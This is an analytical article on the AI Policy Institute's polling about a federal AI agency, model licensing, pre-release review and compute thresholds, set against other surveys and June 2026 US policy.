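# AI Policy Institute polling on a federal AI agency, licensing and compute limits

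## The institute, Colson's aims and how the surveys are made

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American non-profit that polls voters about artificial intelligence and publishes the results for politicians and journalists. Daniel Colson, who had co-founded the financial-technology company Reserve, founded the institute in 2023 and remains its executive director. Many of its questions concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Its surveys repeatedly cover a federal agency for AI, a government licence or approval before a company releases a powerful model, and limits tied to the computing power used in training. In the first survey, in July 2023, 56% of voters favoured an agency, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

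### Licences, approvals and thresholds

Licensing requires a company to get a government permit before it builds or releases certain models. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists it first among the five pillars of the senators' framework. Pre-deployment approval requires a government body to clear a particular model before its developer releases it. *Check Before Launch*, a memo from the think tank Third Way, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Department of Commerce, review models and block only those that pose unacceptably high risks. A government could require licensed companies to get approval for each new model, or require approval without any licensing.

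A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as 10^26 operations, above which legal duties apply, though the threshold itself forbids nothing. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report to the government if they crossed that level. *The AI Executive Order*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says GPT-3 needed about 318 times less computation. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a much stricter rule at a lower threshold, under which nobody could train a model past 10^25 operations without a licence. Any such figure is a little arbitrary, and LawAI, a legal research group, compares it to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66. LawAI expects lawmakers to update thresholds as the technology changes. A cap, meaning an amount of computation that no company may exceed, would go further than reporting or licensing,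 so a person could support a threshold without supporting a cap.

These distinctions also matter in current politics. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily submit models for federal review. The policy analyst Neil Chilson, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing or preclearance. By August the Center for American Progress was arguing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the resulting framework was voluntary in name only.

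### What the institute set out to do

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was openly an advocacy group as well as a pollster from the start. Its launch release of August 2023, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, said that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues" and that AIPI would fill the gap. Its mission included channelling how Americans feel about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

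Roughly, the plan was for polls to show that most voters wanted AI slowed down or regulated, giving politicians a reason to support such policies. The polls would also establish AIPI as an expert that lawmakers consult, and AIPI would then give them its own recommendations. The release also acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics", a weakness in the plan because politicians can ignore a large majority with little electoral risk if few of the people in it base their vote on the issue.

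AIPI now describes itself in more neutral terms, as an independent research organisation. The AI Policy Network, which Colson also founded and directs, does the lobbying. The institute is a 501(c)(3) charity, which restricts its lobbying, while the Network is a 501(c)(4) and may lobby freely. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI policy director, handles the Network's dealings with Congress and the executive branch, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

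There is little separation between the two. In early 2026 AIPI polled voters in toss-up House districts and in states with competitive Senate races. The institute's release, *New Polling* (2026), quotes only Beall, who concluded "that's why we need AI legislation now".

### What Colson has endorsed

Colson's own position is harder to establish than his organisation's purpose, because he nearly always talks about what polls show voters want or reject. In AIPI's releases and his 2024 comments to TIME magazine, he does not call in his own name for a federal AI agency, a licensing regime or a cap on training, though he comes closer to doing so for some of these than for others.

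Colson's clearest remark about an agency dates from July 2024, after the Supreme Court had limited federal agencies' power to extend broad laws to new circumstances. He told TIME that because Congress was so slow, there was much interest in being able to "delegate authorities to existing agencies or a new agency", and that the ruling made this harder. He was describing the mood in Washington, perhaps sympathetically.

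Colson went further when discussing a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 proposal to require safety testing of advanced AI models, would have created the Division to oversee them. When the AI company Anthropic sought amendments, AIPI polled Californians on the changes and published the results as *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047*. Colson listed abolishing the Division among the changes that voters reject, and told policymakers that the public wanted the bill as it stood before the technology companies had altered it. His statements strongly suggest that he supported the bill, including the Division.

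There is less evidence of Colson's views on licensing. On 11 August 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) reported majority support for a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits. Colson said that voters prefer "responsible development", but he did not mention licences. Pre-deployment approval fits his later language better. In June 2024 AIPI offered voters an option under which a government board would certify new models before release, and in AIPI's *New Poll: Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures* Colson said that voters back "an active government approach". He described to TIME a "third way" between stopping AI and giving industry free rein. A certification board would fit that description, but so would several weaker schemes.

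The statement closest to a call for limits on training came at the launch: "policymakers can make rules on which AI experiments are worth the risks". Taken at face value, this would let a government forbid some training runs, though Colson gave no figure or procedure. His defence of SB 1047 also committed him to some use of compute thresholds, since the bill determined which models it covered by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, treated that choice as key to the whole debate. But the bill's threshold triggered duties and set no cap on training.

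The AI Policy Institute's home page now mentions "compute infrastructure oversight" and "pre-deployment safety evaluation" as frameworks that can help. It does not attribute either to Colson or say whether a failed evaluation would block a release. Colson's June 2026 comments in the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) were about export controls, which restrict who abroad may buy advanced chips but do not limit the size of the models American companies can train.

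### How AIPI runs a survey

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) hired the polling company YouGov for its first two surveys. YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points, and another 1,118 that September. By the autumn AIPI was doing its own fieldwork. It surveyed 1,132 registered voters for *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations*, a poll on the Biden executive order, using Lucid, a platform that supplies survey respondents. By 2026 it was using a similar supplier, Cint Exchange.

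Cint's panels are opt-in, so their members sign up to answer questionnaires rather than being drawn at random from the electorate. The raw sample may therefore differ a lot from the voting public, and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) adjusts it before publishing the results. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, describes two adjustments.

AIPI uses attention checks, questions planted to catch people who click without reading. It keeps the answers of those who fail but gives them less weight. It also weights responses by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. If voters without a degree made up 60% of the electorate but only 40% of the sample, each of their answers would count one and a half times. Weighting corrects imbalances only in the traits it includes, and people who sign up for online surveys could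 easily differ from other people in how they feel about technology.

AIPI then publishes toplines, which list the questions with the overall answers, and crosstabs, which break down the same answers by party, age, sex and other groups.

### Margins of error and party gaps

The margin of error is how far sampling chance alone could move a result, at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or ±3.1 points for 1,007 people. AIPI reports ±4.2 points for June 2026, which makes the survey about as precise as a simple random sample of 540 people. The likely reason is weighting, which reduces precision when some people's answers count for much more than others'.

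The same sum for other national surveys shows how little the headline sample size can mean:

| Survey | Respondents | Stated margin | Random sample with the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 (YouGov) | 1,001 | ±3.3 | about 880 |
| AI Policy Institute, autumn 2023 (Lucid) | 1,132 | ±3.8 | about 670 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,481 | ±5.0 | about 380 |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 (Cint) | 1,007 | ±4.2 | about 540 |
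| AI Policy Institute, 18 June 2026 | 1,023 | ±3.9 | about 630 |

The June 2024 survey has the largest margin of error of the five, even though it has the most respondents. None of these margins accounts for the risk that an opt-in panel differs from the electorate in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

This matters little for majorities of 65% or 80%, but it matters a good deal for comparisons between parties. One chapter of the June 2026 report is titled "Partisan differences are negligible", but the survey is too small to support that claim. It included about 339 Republicans and presumably a similar number of Democrats. If each group shrinks in the same proportion as the whole sample, each has about 183 effective respondents. A result near 50% in a group that size has a margin of error of about ±7 points. The gap between two such groups has a margin of about ±10 points, because chance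 can move both figures (the single margin is multiplied by √2).

If the survey finds a party gap of less than about 10 points, the parties may not differ at all, but they may also differ by more than the survey found. On one question about a formal review before release, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans were in favour, but actual support could be up to 12 points higher among Republicans or up to 8 points higher among Democrats. The margin of error on the party gap is smaller when support is very high. For the question on a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which had 86% support, the margin is about 7 points, and the 5-point party gap is still within it.

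The chapter also left out a gap between the parties on formal review. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported from the same survey that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a formal review process. The newspaper's overall figure, 68%, matches the result of a second question, which made respondents choose between a review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach. The 12-point gap is larger than chance alone would explain, and it is wider than the 11-point gap on export controls that AIPI called the widest in the study. The data support the more modest claim that majorities of both parties favour review.

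### The sponsor objection

AIPI wants regulation, and it chooses the questions, their wording, which answers go in the headline and when the results appear. It split its July 2023 survey between two releases and did the same with the September one. It published the second batch of September results as *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*. A group that asks dozens of questions and leads with the most striking answers will give a lopsided picture, even if it acts in good faith and every question is fair.

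AIPI has also reported one of its poll results inconsistently. Its launch release reported that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, and The Hill reported 72% at the time. AIPI's home page now gives 82% and 8%. The higher number looks like a careless error, but TIME repeated it in 2024.

AIPI's first answer to the objection is to publish its question wording, and it has at times explained its choices. In *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, for example, it said it had avoided the technical term "weights" because few respondents would know it. It also says that it pairs policy options with their strongest objections. Publishing the wording is very useful because anyone can spot a loaded phrase, but it doesn't show which questions AIPI never asked. By AIPI's account, the June 2026 questions included three dangers of AI (bioweapons, cyberattacks and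 loss of human control) and one drawback of regulating it (slower innovation).

The second answer is a validation study. In 2023 AIPI paid YouGov to repeat a set of AIPI's questions with identical wording and the same target population. AIPI reports that the results "tracked closely across items" but gives no figures. If the match was as close as AIPI says, its cheaper panel was producing results similar to YouGov's, at least in 2023. The study can't show whether the questions were slanted, because a leading question would skew answers on both panels. It is also a weak test of volunteer bias, since YouGov also relies on people who have joined an online panel.

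A poll from September 2024 is better evidence. After critics attacked AIPI's surveys on SB 1047, Colson wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* found that 62% of likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Having a sceptical co-author made little difference on the basic question of whether voters supported the bill, since AIPI alone had found 59% to 20% in July, in *New Poll: California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, and 65% to 25% in August.

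An opponent of the bill helped write the opposing case for the September poll, which may have made a large difference to how many voters preferred each side's arguments. In August, the opposing case accused the bill's supporters of fear-mongering, and voters preferred the supporters' arguments by 70% to 16%. In September, it warned of concentrated power in the AI industry and argued that long-term risks were a matter for national government, and the supporters' lead narrowed to 54% to 28%. Some voters may have changed their minds in the six weeks between the polls, but a shift of that size is about what one would expect from the opponent's help with the wording.

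## Questions about a federal agency

In AIPI's July 2023 survey, 56% of respondents supported a federal agency regulating AI, 14% were opposed and 30% were unsure, The Hill reported. AIPI put the ratio of support to opposition at more than 3 to 1 overall and 2 to 1 among Republicans.

A 2-to-1 ratio of support to opposition can fall short of a majority if enough people are unsure. If 30% of Republicans were unsure, the same share as among all voters, about 47% were in favour and 23% against. Republican support would pass 50% only if fewer than a quarter were unsure. Axios' *Exclusive poll*, which published the results first, reported that majorities in both parties supported federal regulation. That may be true of other questions in the survey, but it doesn't follow from this ratio.

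### A new agency, or any agency

The question probably didn't include the word "new". AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue the research group updated until January 2024, lists the item as "A federal agency regulating the use of artificial intelligence". AIPI and The Hill described it similarly. But the technology site Voicebot, in *Most Americans Want Federal AI Regulation* (2023), reported 56% support for "the creation of" such an agency.

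A voter could want the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Commerce to regulate AI and still object to creating another agency. Colson's 2024 remark to TIME also left open whether a new or existing agency should do the regulating.

It is safer to read the 56% as support for federal regulation in general. AI Impacts reports that 57% in the same survey preferred government regulation and 18% preferred industry self-regulation. Those figures are so close to 56% and 14% that many voters may have treated the two questions as one.

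Journalists also read a Monmouth University poll this way. The January 2023 poll asked about "a federal agency", again without the word "new". The Hill's *78 percent say AI-written news articles would be a bad thing* (2023) linked the result to Representative Ted Lieu's call for a separate AI agency and reported that 55% supported a proposal like his.

### Other pollsters in 2023

At least six other polls that year asked Americans similar questions. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) and the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) compared the agency's role to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) used wording very close to AIPI's. AI Impacts also lists polls by Public First, Data for Progress and Ipsos.

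The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't take a side.

| Pollster, 2023 | Body described | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll, January | Federal agency, likened to the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Public First, March | New agency similar to the FDA | 50% | 23% | 27% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | Dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 11% | 70% |
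| Rethink Priorities, April | Federal agency, likened to the FDA | 70% | 21% | 9% | 77% |
| Ipsos, April | Oversight body dedicated to AI | 69% | 18% | 13% | 79% |
| AIPI, July | Federal agency | 56% | 14% | 30% | 80% |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September | Federal agency | 62% | 38% | 0% | 62% |

AIPI's result shows the third-lowest support of the seven, but the highest when undecided voters are excluded. Which figure is the better measure of support depends on how those voters would have answered if pressed.

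### What happens to the unsure

AIPI's 30% "not sure" share is not unusual for a question that offers that option. When the Tech Oversight Project (2023), a group that campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, asked whether Congress should act swiftly to regulate AI, 31% were not sure. Monmouth's telephone interviewers recorded "don't know" only if the respondent volunteered it, and just 4% did.

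Vanderbilt provides the best comparison with AIPI. It asked whether people would support or oppose "having a federal agency regulate the use of artificial intelligence" and offered only those two answers. Support was 6 points higher than in AIPI's poll two months earlier, and opposition was 24 points higher. If the two samples held the same views, AIPI's unsure voters would have split about 4 to 1 against the agency. Sampling error makes that ratio very rough, but even at the edge of the margin of error, only about 11 of the 30 points from unsure voters would have gone to support.

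The samples differed, since Vanderbilt's polling company surveyed all adults and YouGov surveyed registered voters. Still, the comparison is evidence against the 80% figure, which assumes that unsure voters would split like everyone else. Roughly 60% is a better guess at what AIPI would have found without a "not sure" option. But 56% support would be a majority even if every unsure voter was opposed.

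One possible explanation is that people with no view on an AI agency fall back on their view of the government. AI Impacts lists a Fox News poll from April 2023 in which 76% of voters thought it very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 39% had at least some confidence that it could do so properly. In the Ipsos poll that found 69% support for an oversight body, only 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, and 49% wanted a minor one. A voter who wants some oversight but doubts the government would do it well could easily choose "not sure".

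### Comparisons with the FDA

Comparing the agency to the FDA gives respondents a clearer idea of what it would do and suggests approval before sale. This might reduce support, and Monmouth's result is consistent with that: 36% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats were in favour. In Vanderbilt's poll, which didn't make the comparison, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats were in favour.

But Rethink Priorities made the same comparison three months after Monmouth and found 70% support, 15 points more, which is too large a gap to be sampling error. Rethink Priorities asked whether AI "should be regulated by a federal agency", which some people may have taken as asking whether AI should be regulated at all. Pollsters who ask that question find very high support. In a 2022 Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE, 82% agreed.

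Other differences between the polls could also explain the gap in their results. Rethink Priorities recruited people through the online platform Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population, whereas Monmouth drew a random sample. Rethink Priorities also ran its poll after technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause on some AI research, so AI was more in the news.

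General pessimism about AI is an unlikely explanation. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of respondents expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 9% in Monmouth's poll, though part of that gap arises because Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of answer. People who expected more good were less likely to want regulation. Rethink Priorities also warned that on such an unfamiliar subject, pollsters might be collecting "pseudo-opinions", or answers people make up on the spot.

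### An agency with a job description

The Program for Public Consultation (2024), a University of Maryland group, tried to deal with respondents' unfamiliarity by explaining the proposal before asking about it. It based its agency on a bill by Senator Michael Bennet for a commission on digital platforms. The new agency would have four duties: watching for emerging problems, defining best practices, recommending regulations to Congress and the executive branch, and enforcing whatever regulations they adopted. These duties didn't include licensing companies or approving models, so the agency would be weaker than the FDA in an important respect.

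Respondents then read two arguments for the agency and two against it. About 51% found it convincing that the agency would duplicate existing ones and stifle innovation, and 61% found it convincing that corporations could lobby a single agency more easily. The two supporting arguments convinced 85% and 80%. After reading the arguments, 74% favoured the agency and 26% opposed it. Support was 81% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans.

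The Program also asked people to rate the proposal from 0 to 10 before giving a final answer. About 67% rated it above the midpoint, 15% at the midpoint and 19% below. When people had to choose, support and opposition each ended up 7 points higher, as if those in the middle had split evenly. By contrast, the Vanderbilt comparison implied a 4 to 1 split against the agency. A description and a debate may have reassured some doubters, though a middling rating isn't quite the same as being unsure.

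In 2026 the Program for Public Consultation (2026) asked a one-sentence version of its question, in which people favoured or opposed a new federal agency "dedicated to artificial intelligence". The question briefly listed the same four duties and included no arguments. *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reported that 80% were in favour in a national survey of 2,509 adults in February, including 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The Program then surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts between late May and late June. Support ranged from 75% to 83%, and was at least 66% among Republicans in every state and district. Many of the districts had only about 400 respondents, so chance alone could produce a spread of 8 points, and there is little sign that support differs from place to place.

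The national figure is 6 points higher than in 2024, but the Program for Public Consultation had dropped the opposing arguments, which could explain all of the rise. Its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the Program chose that year's policies, including the agency, because they had won support from both parties in its earlier, longer surveys. In both years, people answered questions about deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) shortly before the question about the agency, which may have made them more likely to favor a regulator.

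Republican support has risen with each of these polls, from 36% (Monmouth) to 54% (Vanderbilt), 68% and 79%, while Democratic support went from 70% to 85%. These increases may not be a trend in opinion, because no pollster asked the same question throughout. Over the series, the questions stopped likening the agency to the FDA and began listing fairly mild duties for it.

The most recent result comes from the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported in October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. "Bipartisan" suggests a commission with members from both parties, and the word appeals to voters who distrust the other party. The Harvard CAPS/Harris AI questions that AI Impacts lists from July 2023 had no "unsure" share. If the same was true in 2026, 26% were opposed, and the result is close to the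 Program's 2024 result.

### Putting the federal testing body into law

AIPI has also asked whether Congress should take the much smaller step of giving the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, evaluates AI models and works with companies by agreement, but it has no power to regulate them. Congress never created it by statute, so a president could abolish it.

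AIPI asked 1,228 people the question in January 2025 and repeated it in its June 2026 survey of likely voters. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the results.

| Group | January 2025: support / oppose / not sure | June 2026: support / oppose / not sure | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56 / 12 / 32 | 64 / 17 / 20 | 82%, then 79% |
| Democrats | 63 / 11 / 26 | 67 / 18 / 15 | 85%, then 79% |
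| Republicans | 48 / 14 / 38 | 66 / 18 / 16 | 77%, then 79% |
| Independents | 57 / 9 / 34 | 57 / 13 / 29 | 86%, then 81% |

Support rose by 8 points and opposition by 5, but among people who took a side, the share in support fell slightly. The main change is that fewer people were unsure. This is probably partly due to the sample, since likely voters tend to follow politics more closely. "Not sure" answers also fell from 21% to 12% on a similar pair of questions about whether to prioritise innovation or keeping AI from America's enemies.

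The 18-point rise among Republicans is too large to be chance, but AIPI had changed the wording in ways that would appeal to them. In 2025 it described a body that developed voluntary standards, worked with "diverse communities" and protected individual rights as well as national security. In 2026 it described one that tested American and foreign systems for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and gave supporters' argument that a law would help maintain American leadership. AIPI also added an opposing argument about bureaucracy and government influence, which would tend to lower support and may be why opposition rose among Democrats.

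The politics had changed too. President Trump took office on the second day of the 2025 survey, and AIPI told respondents that a law would preserve the institute "regardless of administration". Republicans could have taken this to mean protecting a Biden-era body from Trump. By June 2026 the body was part of Trump's administration, and the "future administration" that might weaken it could well be a Democratic one.

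Support for the institute in AIPI's 2025 survey varied with the wording of the question. Straight after the first question, AIPI asked the same people about a bill that would authorise the institute and also set up testing facilities, prize competitions, shared datasets and international cooperation. Support fell from 56% to 47%, a bigger change than the rise over the next 17 months. Congress tends to legislate in packages like this, so the 47% may be the better guide to how voters would respond to an actual bill. For example, a bill published by the Senate Commerce Committee combines provisions on the Center with testbeds, international coalitions and a review of regulatory barriers.

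## Questions about licences and approval before release

In its first survey, in July 2023, AIPI asked about licences only as part of a package that would require companies to get a licence to produce advanced AI models and require the models to undergo safety evaluations and audits by independent experts. AIPI reported that 64% of voters supported the package and 13% opposed it. In the same survey, 65% supported and 11% opposed requiring that advanced models be shown to be safe before release. According to AI Impacts, respondents read brief arguments before answering both questions.

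Support for licensing alone could be higher or lower than 64%, because the question asked about a package that included both licences and independent audits. Some voters may have supported it only for the audits, whether or not they disliked licences, and others may have opposed it because of the licence. The proof-of-safety question didn't involve a licence and got almost the same result, which suggests that most people were reacting to the general idea of safety checks.

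Ipsos had asked about licensing separately in April 2023. In its online survey of 1,120 people, 74% supported "requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certifications" and 12% opposed it. This is better evidence, though "certifications" could mean something much weaker than a government permit, such as a professional qualification for programmers. The survey also asked about nine other possible government actions, and nine of the ten had at least 62% support, so some people may have agreed with whatever was listed. Still, slightly more people supported licences than a task force to study the ethics of AI (71%), a far milder idea.

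### The certifying board

By June 2024, AIPI was describing a policy much closer to pre-deployment approval. Companies would have to meet security standards and take safety measures, and could release a new model only after a government oversight board certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks. In AIPI's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% of voters preferred this approach, including 84% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, while 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves and face prosecution if their models were used illegally.

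AIPI said it had forced voters to choose among four approaches, but those two figures add up to 104%, so they can't both be shares of a single four-way choice. AIPI's release didn't explain the discrepancy. Most likely voters chose between two approaches at a time, as they did in AIPI's next survey on the subject, and the release combined results from different pairs. In that later survey, "no regulation" got 7% against the certifying board but 18% against a ban on larger systems, so the 24% could easily have come from a pairing without the board. Or AIPI may have asked people to rate each approach separately. Either way, the 80% for the board and the 24% for self-regulation didn't come from a direct choice between the two.

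The later survey, which AIPI conducted for the news site Transformer in January 2025, is easier to interpret. AIPI called the option "safety mandates" and set it against "no regulation", under which only users would be responsible for illegal uses of AI. Respondents chose safety mandates by 73% to 7%, with 20% unsure. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* highlighted the equal support across parties, with 74% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans choosing mandates. Colson told the site that support for "core policy asks" was strong on both sides.

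This is AIPI's clearest question about approval, but the option that included the board also included mandatory safety measures and security standards. A voter who wanted only the safety measures had no better option than to choose all three.

A year later, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had dropped the board from the option. Its *Generic Toplines* (2026), from a January survey of ten toss-up House districts, calls the option "regulatory guardrails" and replaces the sentence about certification with a requirement that models "incorporate guardrails to address extreme risks". AIPI used the same description in its June 2026 national survey, so the 78% of voters who chose guardrails there were not choosing pre-deployment approval. A company could comply by building in the safeguards and then release its model without seeking approval.

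| Survey | Must a board certify the model? | Dangers named | Regulation | No regulation | Not sure | Regulation, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, national | Yes | Bioweapons, cyberattacks | 73% | 7% | 20% | 91% |
| January 2026, toss-up House districts | No | Bioweapons, AI evading human control | 81% | 8% | 11% | 91% |
| June 2026, national | No | Bioweapons, AI evading human control | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |

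In February 2026 AIPI also surveyed eight states with competitive Senate races, where guardrails won by 81% to 6%, the AI Policy Institute reported.

Support was higher without the board, but only because fewer people were unsure. Among people who took a side, support was the same with or without it. The share who were unsure probably fell because AIPI's 2026 samples consisted of likely voters and AI had been in the news a lot more. Perhaps few voters object to a certifying board. Or perhaps "no regulation" is so unpopular that any sensible-sounding rule would beat it by about ten to one, in which case the 73% is weak evidence of what voters think about the board.

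### Required, formal and drug-style review

Three of AIPI's June 2026 questions dealt more closely with approval before release than the guardrails question did. One offered a choice between voluntary review, in which companies could let the government test their models, and required review, in which they would have to submit their most advanced models before releasing them. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%.

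In another question, AIPI told voters that some officials wanted a process like the one for new drugs, while others feared red tape. 68% of voters preferred a formal review before models "can be widely released", while 20% preferred a light touch, with companies mostly testing their own models. AIPI also asked about formal review on its own, giving an argument for each side, and found 65% in favour and 19% opposed.

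AIPI didn't say in any of these questions that the government could block a model's release. The comparison with drugs implies it, and the opponents' argument in the formal review question was that officials would have "too much control over which AI products reach the public". But a voter could reasonably have imagined a review that ended in a report and advice. The results are therefore good evidence that voters support mandatory review, but weaker evidence that they support a veto.

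The table shows all eight questions that AIPI counts as framings of federal oversight. The party columns give support for the oversight option.

| June 2026 question | Oversight | Alternative or opposed | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Bioweapons named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% | 74% | Yes |
| Bill requiring companies to test before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% | 69% | No |
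| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% | 70% | Yes |
| Drug-style review or light touch | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% | 63% | No |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% | 62% | No |
| Formal review process | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% | 65% | No |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% | 57% | No |
| Government national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% | 56% | Yes |

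Republican support ranged only from 62% to 66% across the three questions closest to approval. Democratic support ranged from 64% to 76%, and was lowest of the three for the formal review process, which AIPI introduced as something White House officials were considering. Even fewer Democrats supported the national-security testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies. Some Democrats were probably reacting more to the Trump administration than to the idea of review.

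Age mattered too. Only 50% of voters under 35 preferred required review, the AI Policy Institute reported, compared with 65% of all voters.

### Does the wording explain the majorities?

AIPI argues that wording can't explain its results, because oversight won at least 59% in all eight questions and always led by at least 5 to 2. This is decent evidence that the majority doesn't depend on a single phrase, but it is weakened by the fact that the questions describe quite different policies. A person could want companies to test their own models and still oppose letting the government review them.

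The answers may not be independent either. AIPI's report mentions split-sample experiments, in which different people see different wordings, but the toplines don't list a reduced sample size for any of the eight questions. If every respondent was asked all eight, they answered six of them in a row, and those who had just endorsed government testing may have wanted to stay consistent.

The alternative offered clearly affected the answers. Only 8% chose "no regulation", but between 20% and 24% chose voluntary review, company-led standards or a light touch. Support for the oversight option was 10 to 16 points lower in those questions than in the guardrails question. Hardly anyone in Washington was proposing no rules at all for developers, whereas voluntary review was government policy at the time of the survey. The 65% to 22% result is therefore more useful to a politician than the 78% to 8%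 one, even though AIPI put the latter first.

Naming bioweapons seems to have mattered less. Average support was 69% in the three questions that named them and 66% in the other five, and the question with the lowest support named bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differ in other ways, and because the government testing question came first, so everyone had read about bioweapons before reaching the questions that didn't name them.

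An earlier AIPI question emphasized a specific danger much more. In June 2024, as TIME reported, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. AIPI had defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, which few people would oppose.

AIPI also wrote the opposing arguments. In 2026 these were mostly about red tape, slower innovation and government control. AIPI didn't mention that costly reviews might entrench the largest companies, or that an administration might use its power to punish a company it disliked. The omitted arguments might have persuaded more people. In AIPI's joint poll on SB 1047, the supporters' arguments had a much smaller lead once an opponent had helped write the opposing ones.

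In the January 2026 survey of House districts, 76% of voters supported a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release, and 10% opposed it. A bill that rewarded voluntary testing with protection from lawsuits was less popular, with 58% in favour and 23% against. The difference gives some idea of how much voters care about testing being mandatory, but the lawsuit protection may have put them off more than the voluntary testing did, since voters in the same survey favoured holding AI companies legally responsible for serious harm by 68% to 15%.

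### Other polls on testing and approval

In May 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and family life, commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans about the White House's plans to vet AI models. The institute's *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reported that 82% of voters supported vetting before release, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Support was 90% among Trump voters and 79% among Harris voters.

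This is 17 points more support than AIPI found for a formal review process a month later. AIPI's question included an argument against the process, and the Institute for Family Studies reports no such argument in its own, so AIPI's wording was probably the tougher of the two on this subject. The Institute for Family Studies also found that the gap between Trump and Harris voters disappeared when it asked about safety evaluations without mentioning the White House. This supports the idea that some Democrats in AIPI's survey were reacting to Trump.

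The polling company Verasight asked about blocking a release, which AIPI's June survey did not. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of 1,690 adults polled on 18 and 19 June 2026 wanted federal officials to be able to stop a company from releasing an AI system "found to pose a risk". A larger share, 89%, supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

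Both figures are probably inflated, because these questions had no "not sure" option and because few people would defend a system already found to be risky. Verasight also asked who should have the final say when the government and a company disagree about safety, this time with a "not sure" option. The government still led companies by 49% to 16%, but fell just short of a majority, with 35% unsure.

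*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports the survey that gave people the fullest case against approval. In it, 1,202 adults read arguments from both sides about AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring, banking and healthcare. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 79% still wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. The word "pass" makes it clear that a program could fail. The question wasn't about frontier models, but the result is the best sign that support for approval can survive a proper debate.

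### The restrictions of June 2026

The White House had been moving towards some kind of review since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said AI models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release. But Trump's order of 2 June created only a voluntary process. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

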